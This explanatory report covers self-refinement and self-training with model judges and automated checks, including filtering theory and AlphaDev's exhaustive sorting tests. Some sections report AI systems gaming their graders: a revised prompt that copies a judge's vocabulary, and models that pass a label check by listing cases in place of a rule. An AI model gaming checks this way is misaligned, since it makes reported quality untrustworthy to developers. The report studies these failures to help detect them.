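When a system repeatedly revises its work to get a higher score from a model judge, the score can rise without the work improving. The self-refinement experiments by Xu and colleagues showed this for translations that a model both wrote and scored. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports a case from a working product, in which an automated process revised the prompt of a defect-finding system. One revision raised the share of explanations that a model judge approved from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had simply adopted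 the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

Training can also make answers worse. Wahi cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that scored answers with a reward model, a network that predicts human preferences. The scores kept rising with training after an independent measure of quality had started to decline.

Wahi's September 2026 paper compares three ways of acting on a judge's scores. It presents a theoretical framework with a small numerical illustration and no new experiments on language models.

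| | Retraining the weights | Selecting among outputs | Revising the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a trick persists | In the new model | Nowhere in the model, but the judge can favour it again | In the saved instructions, examples or memory |
| What limits the change | Computing power and any penalty for drift | The number of candidates | The length of the prompt and the number of edits |
| What a developer can inspect | Weights, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and the judge's choices | The edited text |

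Selection can only choose from answers the unchanged model has already written. If one answer in a thousand contains a trick that fools the judge, a set of eight candidates will include the trick about 0.8% of the time, and a set of 1,000 will include it 63% of the time. Retraining on the selected answers can make the trick common enough to appear in small sets. Revising the prompt can spread it to every future answer at once, although a developer can read the revision and undo it.

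Wahi shows that how far a method moves a model from its starting point does not alone determine how dangerous the method is. A judge that adds ten points to every answer's score is badly calibrated but still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising its scores does no harm. Even a small change to the model can do great harm if it teaches the model a trick that the judge overrates.

If the model is its own judge, retraining it also changes the grading standard every round. A score of 8 from the new model may not mean the same as an 8 from the old one. Rescoring a fixed set of old answers each round would show whether the judge had become more lenient, but it would not reveal a blind spot the judge had from the start.

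### What predicts whether self-grading works

A model's knowledge before training strongly affects whether it can learn from its own majority votes. Rahman and colleagues tested the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, whose instruction-tuned version had failed to learn this way. The base model improved under majority vote after fine-tuning on 43,500 mathematics problems with full written reasoning, but not after fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions. It improved most when it was trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the written reasoning. All the reasoning examples led to correct answers, so the model needed outside information before it could benefit from its own votes. The paper's standard run lasted 496 steps, so these results may not show a later collapse.

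The researchers also tested two possible warning signs. Variety in a model's answers was a poor guide, since the Llama models gave more varied solutions than the Qwen models but learned less. A better sign was whether a solution's working supported its final answer, as judged by another model. The two answers of 0 would have failed this test because the working in each led to a result other than 0.

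Keeping the labels fixed would stop a model from changing the target as it learns, but it can make the training less useful. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as votes from the current one, but produced much less of the useful update. Fresh, varied questions can also keep errors from reinforcing one another, because a model that sees the same questions repeatedly can accumulate the same mistakes.

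Early stopping is the simplest protection, but a developer can't tell from the reward when to stop. Under majority vote, a model whose answers all agree gets full reward whether it has mastered the questions or answers 0 to all of them. A developer without labelled data could check whether unrelated questions have begun to receive the same answer. A small set of questions with known answers would catch more kinds of failure, although the round that scores best on so few questions may do so partly by chance.

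## Can an outside check make generated data safe to train on?

An outside check can make generated data useful for many rounds of training, but over time the model moves towards whatever the check accepts, including any errors it lets through. In most direct comparisons, models trained on checked data improve while models trained on unchecked data stall or decline. The benefit depends on how closely the check matches what the developer wants. A check that only filters data also can't supply answers the model never produces.

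### Sample, check, train and repeat

In filtered self-training, a model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program keeps those that reach a known answer or pass unit tests, which check the code's output on chosen inputs. A model fine-tuned on the accepted solutions then tries the problems again. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced this method for reasoning problems in 2022 as STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, and Avi Singh and colleagues developed it further in ReST-EM. According to *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), both methods restart from the base model each round and train it on the filtered solutions collected so far.

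Checking generated answers against known ones removes errors that a majority vote would keep. *Phantom Gains* (2026) compares the two methods on 256 hard mathematics problems per round. The majority vote kept 246 to 254 examples each round, but only 70–81% of the winning answers were right, so roughly 45 to 75 of the examples had a wrong answer. STaR, which checks against the known answer, kept 205 to 220 examples, all with the right final answer.

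A right answer can come from bad reasoning. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) gives the example of a solution that includes the step 9 × 5 = 50 but ends with the right answer, 45. A filter that compares only final answers accepts this solution. The paper's filter recalculates every step and rejects it.

### Filtered and unfiltered data compared

The clearest comparison between an outside check and a model's own ranking comes from a task whose answers can be checked exactly. Feng and colleagues used 200,000 examples to train a small neural network to calculate the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. The network's answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate for 60.4% of them. But the network's ranking often failed to put an accurate candidate first, and its top-ranked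 candidate was within 1% for only 19.2% of matrices.

The researchers then trained new networks on the generated answers. A network trained on 10 million unfiltered examples, 50 times the original amount, was worse than the one that generated them. When the researchers kept only the accurate answers, accuracy nearly doubled. They also weakened the filter by letting through a random share of the wrong answers. The new network matched the original when that share was about 54%. About 32% of the training answers were then accurate, but the new network reached only about 20%. Retraining added errors of its own, so the filter had to remove enough others to compensate.

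For programs, the quality of the tests matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of MBPP, a set of simple Python problems, whose original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a longer set of tests rejected. Only about half of those programs were wrong. The lenient tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on held-out problems. False passes persisted over 800 training steps but became no more common.

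Adding more tests does not always help. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), requiring each solution to pass two generated tests instead of one raised the trained model's accuracy by 3 points, but requiring more than two lowered it again, possibly because generated tests can be wrong. If each test independently rejected 10% of correct programs, requiring programs to pass four tests would discard about a third of the correct ones.

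Filtering made less difference in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), which trained a model to write a chain of 20 solutions to each programming problem. One version trained on every generated solution and another only on those that passed the tests. Compared with the original model, both solved substantially more problems at least once. But the researchers trained each version only once and gave the two different amounts of training, so the result doesn't show that wrong solutions are harmless.

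### A large gain with no check

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, reported a large improvement from almost unfiltered data. They sampled one solution from the model for each of about 10,000 competition problems, removed only empty answers and one-line stubs, and fine-tuned the model on the rest. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's first-attempt accuracy on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of recent programming problems, rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. The other five models they tested also improved.

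The gain seems to come from how the researchers sampled the solutions. At some points in a program only one token is right, such as the name of a variable already in use, while at others several tokens could begin a good solution. A high temperature adds useful variety where several tokens would work, but it causes mistakes where only one would. The researchers changed the temperature and cut off the least probable tokens. Training on the resulting samples made those tokens even less likely, so the model could use a higher temperature with fewer mistakes.

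An extreme test supports this explanation. With a temperature of 2 and no cut-off, about 62% of outputs contained no usable code, but training on them still raised accuracy to 48.1%. Most of that gain can't have come from imitating correct programs. Adjusting the original model's temperature without training gave an accuracy of only 41.3% to 43.5%.

The result is therefore a narrow exception to the need for filtering. The researchers ran a single round and did not compare it with training on a filtered version of the same solutions. The size of the gain also depends on the settings, since a separate search over settings for the same model peaked at 49.7%. In the Lee and Liang experiment described earlier, unfiltered solutions made a model worse at programming, but they were sampled at a temperature of only 0.8, which may have produced less of the useful reshaping.

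Repeating the method could also undo its benefit. By the temperature formula given earlier, sampling at a temperature of 2 reduces the odds in favour of the right token from 9:1 to 3:1. A second round would reduce them to 1.7:1, unless the cut-off removed the wrong token.

### How accurate a check must be

The theorem by Feng and colleagues for a two-way classifier, described earlier, also shows how accurate a check must be. If a share p of the generated labels is wrong, the check must be less than (1 − p)/p times as likely to accept a wrong label as a right one. It can therefore be almost four times as likely to accept a wrong label when 20% of the labels are wrong, but must be less than a quarter as likely when 80% are wrong. In simulations with limited data and one imperfect check, the model performed best with about 10,000 examples and got worse as more were added.

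A more capable model is not necessarily a better check. In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of a collection of news articles with human summaries, then had it summarise the whole collection. A model trained on the eighth of these summaries that best matched the human ones beat a model trained on all the human summaries. Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but when it chose which of Llama-2's summaries to keep, the result was about as good as choosing at random. Llama-2's own choices worked better. They favoured articles that were easy to learn from, and the larger collection also gave the model articles it hadn't trained on.

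Rule-based checkers in mathematics tend to err by rejecting right answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tests one remedy, in which a small model reconsiders only the answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 2.6 to 2.8 points from another system of this kind, but nobody reported how many wrong answers its small model accepted.

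### Where a biased check leads

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in linear regression, a check that helps for a few rounds can do harm over many. The simplest case in the proof has one unknown number. A model starts with an estimate x based on real data. In each round, it generates numbers from a bell curve centred on x with a standard deviation of 1. The check accepts numbers between c − r and c + r, and the average of the accepted numbers becomes the new x.

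If x is below c, the lower limit cuts off more of the bell curve than the upper one, so the average of the remaining numbers lies between x and c. If x is above c, the estimate moves down towards c in the same way. The estimate therefore gets closer to c every round and settles there, apart from random error, which larger batches reduce. The true value has no effect on this, and the original data affect only the starting point.

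Suppose the true value is 0 and the check accepts numbers from −1.5 to 2.5. The range includes the true value but is centred on 0.5, so the check is biased. If the real data gave a first estimate of −0.4 and each round generates unlimited numbers, the estimate changes as follows.

| Round | Estimate | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
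| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The error almost disappears after two rounds, but after ten the estimate is worse than at the start. A stricter check with the same centre would bring the estimate to the same endpoint faster, while a check centred on 0 would bring it to the true value.

If the check has only one limit, the estimate has no centre to settle on, and Yi and colleagues prove that it drifts without bound. For example, a check that rejects only numbers that are too low pushes the estimate up in every round. A judge that marks down short answers but never long ones could similarly make answers longer.

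Whether a single round helps depends partly on how much real data the first model had. In the one-number case, the expected squared error after one round is approximately

v/n₁ + v²/n₀ + B²,

where n₀ is the number of real measurements and n₁ the number of accepted generated ones. B is the distance that one round would move a perfect estimate away from the truth, and v is the variance of the accepted numbers as a share of the full bell curve's variance, again starting from a perfect estimate. Since v is below 1, the check reduces random error but adds bias. Before the round, the expected squared error is 1/n₀.

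For the check in the table, v is about 0.73 and B about 0.12. With 20 real measurements, adding unlimited generated ones reduces the expected squared error from 0.050 to about 0.04. With 100 real measurements, the model starts with a lower error of 0.010, and adding unlimited generated ones doubles it to 0.020, even with the same check.

Yi and colleagues also retrained an image generator for 40 rounds, starting from 500 handwritten digits. Its images deteriorated severely without a check. With a check trained on 60,000 real images, they improved quickly and then levelled off. The best score was 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Weaker checks brought smaller gains or made the images worse. In a 15-round test on news summaries, training on filtered data improved the model until its score levelled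 off, while training on unfiltered data left the score fluctuating around its starting level.

The proof assumes that each round trains only on newly generated data, so it doesn't show where a loop would end up if it kept its real data.

### Why stricter is not always better

Even an unbiased check can be too strict. In *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*, Sheen and Zhou (2026) analyse linear regression with a check that accepts any generated answer within a distance δ of the correct value. They find that some randomness in the generated answers helps.

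If the model answers with almost no randomness, only answers that were already nearly right can pass the check, and training on them improves the model little. With more randomness, some answers pass because a random deviation happened to cancel the model's error, and training on these corrects the model. When the typical size of the deviations, σ, is larger than both δ and the model's typical error, training on enough accepted answers reduces the squared error inherited from the old model by a factor of roughly (σ/δ)⁴, so doubling σ relative to δ makes the reduction about 16 times larger. But too much randomness leaves few accepted answers to train on, which makes the new model less accurate.

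The result changes when training updates only some of the weights, as many fine-tuning methods do to save compute. As the check becomes stricter, the model's error can first fall and then rise, because errors in the frozen weights still affect the accepted examples and fewer examples remain to average out their effect.

Sheen and Zhou extend the analysis to repeated rounds in which all the weights change. The part of the error left from the first model shrinks by a constant factor each round if δ is small enough relative to σ, but it can't shrink quickly if δ is relatively large.

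### When a list of cases passes for a rule

A check can be exact and still test the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east. In their simplest example, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car". A model could instead answer "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west". This list contains no rule, but it labels both trains correctly, so a check that compares only the labels accepts it.

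The proposed fix is to test each answer again on a copy of the problem in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colours and other properties. The red-car rule still works on the copy, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

The researchers gave each model 1,000 problems at four difficulty levels. The next table shows results for the 250 hardest, where a solution counted as genuine only if it worked under both sets of names.

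| Model | Genuinely solved | Passed only the label check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 problem |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 59 problems |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 problems |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 problems |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 problems |

With the label check alone, GPT-5 nano would have scored about 77% on these problems instead of 3%. Some answers made the list look like a rule by naming particular cars as conditions. GPT-5 mini also took more shortcuts when it reasoned more, going from none on the 1,000 problems at low effort to more than 80 at high effort.

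Helff and colleagues link the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards. They found no shortcuts in the models they believed had been trained without it, but they also found none in two OLMo-3 models that had been trained with it. They had to infer how OpenAI had trained its models.

Their controlled experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the check used to compute the reward. With the label check, rewards on the original and renamed problems began to diverge at about step 250, and the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10 after 500 steps. The gap stayed near zero with the renaming check. This shows that a model can learn the shortcut from a flawed check, at least in this one kind of puzzle.

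Renaming catches lists of names, but it would miss a list of descriptions, such as "a train goes east if it has one red car, or two short green cars, or a long blue car". Renaming doesn't change the trains' properties, so the list would still pass. Testing it on new trains with different combinations of properties could expose it.

### What filtering cannot restore

Filtered data contain more examples of the problems that a model already solves often. Suppose a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 5%. Eight attempts at each give an average of 7.2 accepted solutions to the easier problem and 0.4 to the harder one, so the easier problem gets 18 times as many training examples. A problem that the model never solves gets none. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) discarded such problems when training a model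 to judge its own answers, because they provided little useful signal.

*Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) proves that a loop with a reliable quality check can keep improving even when only a small share of the outside data is good. The proof draws on boosting, a method that combines many barely useful classifiers into an accurate one by concentrating on the cases that are still wrong. Suppose an outside source correctly answers a random 5% of the unsolved questions each round, and the model learns every answer that passes the check. About 60% of the original questions would still be unsolved after ten rounds, but only 8% after fifty. The check has to be very accurate, because 19 out of 20 answers from this source are wrong.

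For some tasks, a program can supply the right answer instead of just testing one. In *The Frontier Must Grow*, the model writes new programs and an interpreter runs them to find their outputs. This gives every program a correct label, even if the model could not have predicted the output. Training on these programs and their outputs roughly doubled a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a fresh exam.

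Formal proof can extend checking to mathematics questions without known answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that rewards a majority answer only if a program can prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. One model trained this way averaged 35.40% accuracy across nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56% when trained on known answers. But Lean confirms only the formal statement, which may not match the original question. Of the answers the method accepted, 84.5% were right.

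Essays, advice and many other tasks have no such test, so developers have to rely on human or model judges. A model that gets better at a task doesn't necessarily get better at judging answers to it. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to solve mathematics problems, its accuracy at judging another model's solutions fell from 59.8% to 55.2%, although a larger Qwen model improved from 64.5% to 68.8%. Training the models to judge their own solutions improved judging at all three model sizes, but this training used known answers, which open-ended tasks usually lack.

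## How does AlphaDev work, and what does its correctness check guarantee?

AlphaDev's check guarantees that a short sorting program gives the right output for every possible input. It runs each candidate on every possible order of the numbers, including orders with ties, so it rejects every wrong program, whereas a majority vote can accept a wrong answer if it is popular. The guarantee depends on these programs using only a few kinds of instruction. It doesn't cover speed or tasks where the team could test only some of the inputs.

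### Writing a program as a game

Programmers usually write in a language such as C++, and a compiler translates their code into assembly instructions, a processor's basic operations. AlphaDev chooses the assembly instructions directly. The numbers to sort start in memory, and the processor works on them in registers, a small set of storage slots.

AlphaDev's simplest sorting programs use three kinds of instruction. A move copies a value from one place to another. A comparison records whether one value is less than, equal to or greater than another. A conditional move copies a value only if the last comparison had a particular result. Programs made only of these instructions have no branches, so the processor runs the same instructions in the same order for every input.

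In the single-player game, AlphaDev adds one instruction to such a program each turn. Mankowitz and colleagues define the game's state as the program so far, together with the contents of memory and registers after it runs on a set of test inputs. AlphaDev receives a reward for correctness and speed after every turn, and the game ends after a limited number of turns.

The researchers also used their own knowledge to rule out pointless or illegal moves. For example, AlphaDev can't make two comparisons in a row or read a register before anything has been written to it.

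### How AlphaDev learns from its games

The number of possible programs is comparable to the number of possible games of chess or Go, and one wrong instruction can make a whole program incorrect. AlphaDev uses a neural network to narrow the search. The network's policy output gives each possible instruction a probability of being a good next choice. Its value outputs predict the reward still to come, one for correctness and another for speed.

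Before choosing each instruction, AlphaDev explores possible continuations using Monte Carlo tree search. The search at first follows the policy closely, then shifts towards instructions with higher predicted values, while still trying some it has rarely visited. AlphaDev then picks an instruction with probability proportional to how often the search visited it.

Training on the finished games adjusts the policy to match the search's visit counts and the value outputs to match the games' results. In an invented example, the policy gives one instruction a probability of 50% and another 10%, but the search visits the first 20 times out of 100 and the second 60 times. Training would move their probabilities towards 20% and 60%. The next game starts with better guesses, so its search can explore promising sequences of instructions further.

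AlphaDev can still learn mistakes from its own games. If the network undervalues a useful instruction, the search will visit it less often, and the next policy may underuse it too. This can reduce the variety of AlphaDev's programs or keep it from finding the best one, but it can't make a wrong program earn the reward for a correct one. Each game also starts with an empty program, so AlphaDev doesn't carry forward faulty code from earlier games.

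### Why 13 tests can cover every input

Mankowitz and colleagues tested each candidate program for sorting three numbers on all 13 possible orderings of the input. All three numbers differ in six of these orderings, exactly two are equal in another six, and all three are equal in the last.

There are about 8 × 10²⁸ ways to choose three 32-bit integers as input, but these tests are enough because the programs only copy and compare their inputs. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (900, −40, 7) have the same ordering, so every comparison gives the same result for both, and the program makes the same copies. It therefore sorts either both inputs or neither.

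The argument would fail for a program that could do arithmetic or contained fixed numbers, because the program could treat a particular value, like 7, differently. The rule against reading unused registers matters for the same reason, since a leftover value would act like a fixed number that the program could compare with its inputs.

In the earlier model of amplification, this check has a = 1 and b = 0 because it accepts every correct program and no wrong ones. More rounds of search therefore can't make wrong sorting programs more common among those the check accepts.

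However, the check covers only the sorted output. The supplement to the AlphaDev paper prints a 28-instruction program that sorts four numbers, inside a short piece of C++. The program overwrites the register r10, but the surrounding code doesn't list r10 among the registers that the program changes. If a compiler merged this code into a larger function, it could keep another value in r10. The program would then overwrite that value and still pass every sorting test.

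### A program that fails only on ties

Leaving out ties would weaken the guarantee. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, tested their own programs only on inputs whose numbers all differed, which for three numbers means six tests instead of 13. They argued that a program without fixed numbers works the same way on any set of numbers, so one that sorts every arrangement of 1 to n must sort any input.

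A small example, not taken from the paper, shows the gap in this argument. Each instruction names the destination first, as in the paper's notation. Registers r1 and r2 hold the inputs, and a spare register s starts at 0. The table shows the values of all three registers after each instruction.

| Instruction | Meaning | Input (1, 2) | Input (2, 1) | Input (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
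| `cmp r1 r2` | Compare r1 with r2 | less | greater | equal |
| `cmovl s r1` | If less, copy r1 to s | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| `cmovg s r2` | If greater, copy r2 to s | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 1, 1 | 5, 5, 0 |
| `cmovg r2 r1` | If greater, copy r1 to r2 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 2, 1 | 5, 5, 0 |
| `mov r1 s` | Copy s to r1 | 1, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 1 | 0, 5, 0 |

The program sorts (1, 2) and (2, 1) correctly but turns (5, 5) into (0, 5). When the inputs are equal, neither copy to s happens, so the last instruction overwrites an input with the leftover 0. Tests that use only unequal numbers would miss this fault, but AlphaDev's tests would catch it because they include ties.

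The example doesn't show that any of Ullrich and Hack's programs are wrong. The three-number program printed in their paper handles ties correctly. But their tests don't show that the thousands of others they found do too. Running each three-number program on the seven orderings with ties would show which ones do, and would take little compute.

### The zero-one principle for assembly code

Testing every ordering soon takes a lot of computation, because the number of orderings rises from 541 for five inputs to 4,683 for six, 47,293 for seven and 545,835 for eight. Mankowitz and colleagues adapted a shortcut from sorting networks to handle these larger sorts.

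A sorting network is a fixed series of compare-and-swap steps, each of which puts two numbers in order. By the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every sequence of 0s and 1s also sorts every sequence of numbers. Checking a network with six inputs therefore takes only 2⁶ = 64 tests, while seven inputs take 128 and eight take 256.

The documentation for djbsort, a sorting library, explains the principle with the example of a network that wrongly puts 27 before 18. If every input of 27 or more is replaced with 1 and every smaller input with 0, each step still sends the larger value one way and the smaller value the other, so the network puts a 1 before a 0. Any network that fails on ordinary numbers must therefore also fail on some sequence of 0s and 1s.

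Assembly programs can break this rule because they split a compare-and-swap into separate instructions, so a conditional move may copy values other than the two just compared. Replacing numbers with 0s and 1s can also turn "less than" into a tie, which changes whether the move happens. Mankowitz and colleagues give a 26-instruction program that sorts all 16 sequences of four 0s and 1s but fails on (4, 3, 2, 1). Working through its instructions gives (2, 2, 3, 4), which loses the 1 and duplicates the 2.

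Their Assembly Zero-One Principle restores the shortcut by restricting conditional moves. Let u and v be the values in the latest comparison, p the value the next conditional move may copy, and q the value it may overwrite. In the cases below, p and q must each lie between u and v or equal one of them.

| The move happens if | The limit applies when |
|---|---|
| u < v | u < v |
| u ≤ v | u > v |
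| u > v | u > v |
| u ≥ v | u < v |

These are the cases in which a new tie between u and v would change whether the move happens. But if replacing the values with 0s and 1s makes u and v equal, it also makes everything between them equal, so copying p over q makes no difference. A program that meets this condition at every conditional move and sorts all sequences of 0s and 1s will sort every sequence.

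Checking the condition directly would require going through all the orderings again, so the researchers proved that a simpler test is enough. This test requires that, for every input of 0s and 1s, whenever u and v are equal, p and q equal that same value. The tie example above fails at its first conditional move because, with the input (1, 1), the compared values are both 1 but s is 0.

During the search, AlphaDev could make only conditional moves that passed the simpler test. This restriction may exclude some correct programs, possibly including the shortest. Even so, a variant of AlphaDev found programs that were shorter than the best human ones by three instructions for sorting six numbers, two for seven and one for eight.

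### Why a short program may not be fast

A program can be correct and still get a misleading score for speed. In the simplest tasks, AlphaDev used program length as a stand-in for speed, because counting instructions is easy and timing a program is slow and noisy. Mankowitz and colleagues tested this choice by timing correct programs of different lengths and correlating length with running time. A correlation of 1 means running time rises in a straight line with length, and a negative correlation means longer programs tend to be faster.

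| Task | Correlation between length and running time |
|---|---|
| Exactly 3 numbers | 1.00 |
| Exactly 4 numbers | 1.00 |
| Exactly 5 numbers | 0.98 |
| Exactly 6 numbers | 0.99 |
| Exactly 7 numbers | 0.98 |
| Up to 3 numbers | 0.65 |
| Up to 4 numbers | −0.02 |
| Up to 5 numbers | −0.68 |

Program length is a good proxy for speed in the fixed sorts, which always handle the same number of inputs. The variable sorts in the last three rows must branch according to how many numbers they receive, so a long program can be fast if each input uses only a small part of it. In the sort for up to five numbers, selecting short programs would have tended to favour slow ones, even though every selected program sorted correctly.

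For these tasks, Mankowitz and colleagues used measured running time as the reward. For each measurement, they ran a program on 10,000 random inputs, and they took the fifth percentile of 1,000 measurements. They chose a low percentile because interference from other programs usually increases the measured time. They used ten machines for training and 100 for the final comparisons.

Timing every program would still have been too slow, so AlphaDev used the network's predictions of speed during the search and timed fewer than 0.002% of the programs it generated. A wrong prediction could steer the search towards slow programs, but the measured times corrected the predictions, and the final comparison used measured times.

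Separate searches for short programs and fast ones gave very different improvements over the human versions:

| Task | Shortest AlphaDev program | Human program | Reduction in time from AlphaDev's fastest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 numbers | 21 instructions | 33 instructions | 3.9% |
| Up to 4 numbers | 37 | 66 | 5.3% |
| Up to 5 numbers | 63 | 115 | 5.8% |

The fastest program AlphaDev found for sorting up to four numbers uses a different method from the human one. The human program checks how many numbers there are and runs the matching sorting network. AlphaDev's program sorts the first three whenever there are more than two, then uses a shorter routine to insert the fourth if there is one.

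In another test, on a problem from a programming competition, AlphaDev's program had 29 instructions and the human-written program had 13, but AlphaDev's was about 12% faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

Length can also be a poor guide to speed when programs have no branches. Ullrich and Hack timed 5,602 equally short programs for sorting three numbers. In a test that ran each program on its own, the fastest took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9. A high correlation between length and running time across programs of different lengths doesn't help a developer choose among programs of the same length.

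### Tasks without a complete test

AlphaDev's check gave a weaker guarantee for VarInt, a format that stores small whole numbers in fewer bytes than large ones. Each byte holds seven bits of the number and one bit that shows whether another byte follows. For example, 300 becomes the two bytes 10101100 and 00000010. AlphaDev searched for a faster program to decode these bytes.

Mankowitz and colleagues tested correctness on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. The resulting program had 27 instructions, compared with 31 in the human version, and ran about three times as fast. The 80 inputs cover only a small fraction of the billions of numbers the format can represent, and the ordering argument doesn't apply because the program uses arithmetic and fixed values. A program that was wrong only outside the 80 cases would have received the full reward for correctness, though the paper reports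 no such error.

A hash function turns a piece of data, such as a name, into a number that helps a computer find the data quickly. No single number is the right output for a given input, so a developer can't check the function by comparing its outputs with correct answers. A good hash function is fast and seldom gives two different pieces of data the same number, called a collision. A developer can count collisions on sample data, but a low count doesn't show that other data will produce equally few.

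*AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023) reports that AlphaDev made a widely used hash function 30% faster for data of 9 to 16 bytes. Google released the new version in Abseil, an open-source code library. The correctness check for hashing depends partly on the choice of test data, whereas the tests for the fixed sorts cover every possible ordering.

### What AlphaDev changed in three-number sorting

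The best human program for sorting three numbers had 18 instructions, and AlphaDev found one with 17. The human version uses three compare-and-swap steps. Each step takes four instructions: one to save a copy, one to compare and two to move values conditionally. Loading the three numbers from memory and storing the results takes another six.

AlphaDev's saving comes from using information that earlier steps already provide. If the first step in sorting three numbers A, B and C has ensured that B ≤ C, the standard method still finds the smallest number as min(A, B, C). But min(A, B) gives the same answer, because C can't be smaller than B, and the program then needs one fewer saved copy. Mankowitz and colleagues call this the swap move.

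AlphaDev also reduced the program for five numbers from 46 instructions to 42. For four numbers, it only matched the human program's 28.

The shortened step is safe only after the earlier comparison has run. In *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (2023), the programmer justine translated the published fragment into working assembly and ran it on (3, 1, 2). It returned (2, 1, 3) because the fragment isn't a complete sorting program. The program sorted correctly once justine added the missing step.

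### Results in the C++ library

LLVM is an open-source project that maintains compilers and a standard library for C++. In January 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022) proposed adding routines based on AlphaDev's programs to the library. Larger sorting functions divide a long array into small pieces and call these routines many times.

The team first translated the assembly into C++. To sort five numbers, they used a 43-instruction program instead of the 42-instruction one because it gave more efficient C++. The table shows how much the new code reduced running time on three types of processor, according to the supplement to Mankowitz and colleagues' paper.

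| Array length | 32-bit integers | 64-bit integers | Floating-point numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51–60% | 49–60% | 55–67% |
| 4 | 57–70% | 57–70% | 61–75% |
| 5 | 61–71% | 59–74% | 59–79% |
| 16 | 3–9% | 4–11% | From 2% slower to 10% faster |
| 262,144 | 0–1.7% | 0.5–2.8% | From 1.2% slower to 1.6% faster |

The paper's main figures are speed gains of up to 70% for sorting five numbers and about 1.7% for arrays longer than 250,000 elements. The 1.7% figure is near the upper end of the measurements. On Intel's Skylake processors, the new code was 0.4% to 2.1% slower for most of the longer floating-point arrays.

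Most of the gain for short arrays probably came from removing the branches in the previous library code, because a processor loses time whenever it wrongly predicts which way a branch will go. The results for four numbers support this explanation. AlphaDev found no shorter program for that task, and LLVM's code for it is an ordinary sorting network. Running time still fell by 57% to 75%, a gain people could have obtained without discovering a new algorithm.

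LLVM's code uses the swap move for three and five numbers. According to a comment next to it, two of the inputs must already be in order. Applying the move alone to (3, 2, 1), for example, would give (3, 2, 3) and lose the 1. The library uses these routines only for ordinary numbers with simple comparisons.

AlphaDev's exhaustive tests apply to the assembly programs it found, but users run machine code compiled from the C++ translation. The sorting library djbsort comes with tools that check its compiled machine code directly. They convert the instructions back into operations that take the smaller or larger of two numbers, then split the program into merging steps that need relatively few tests. On a two-processor server, the tools verified four versions of the code at every array length up to 1,024 in about 71 minutes. They rely on djbsort's programs consisting of such steps, so they wouldn't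 necessarily work on AlphaDev's.

Measured speed also depends on the choice of inputs. In a test on one computer, justine found that removing the small routines from a sorting function raised its speed from 255 to 275 megabytes per second. The function was justine's own, so the result doesn't contradict the LLVM measurements.

A later change to the LLVM sorting function, unrelated to AlphaDev's discoveries, caused a similar disagreement. Kornienko (2024), in *[libc++] Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit (PR #104902)*, reported that the change made sorting large arrays 1.3 to 2 times as fast but slowed sorting small ones by 5% to 25%. Kornienko's team didn't benefit from the speedup because its software sorted small arrays. The case shows how a benchmark can favour code that is slower in actual use.

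### Shorter programs and cheaper searches

Mankowitz and colleagues claimed that no program shorter than 17 instructions could sort three numbers. They based this claim on a search through about 10³² programs, which took more than three days even with shortcuts. Neri soon published two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023).

The first has 14 instructions and uses a loop, so it runs some of them more than once. The second has 15 and no branches. It compares each pair of numbers and uses the combined results to look up, in a small table, where each number should go. Both programs use instructions other than the moves, comparisons and conditional moves in AlphaDev's 17-instruction program. The original claim was too broad, but it could still hold for programs that use only those three kinds of instruction.

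Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's program, depending on the processor and compiler. Recent compilers turned it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's program, so the longer program was faster even without branches.

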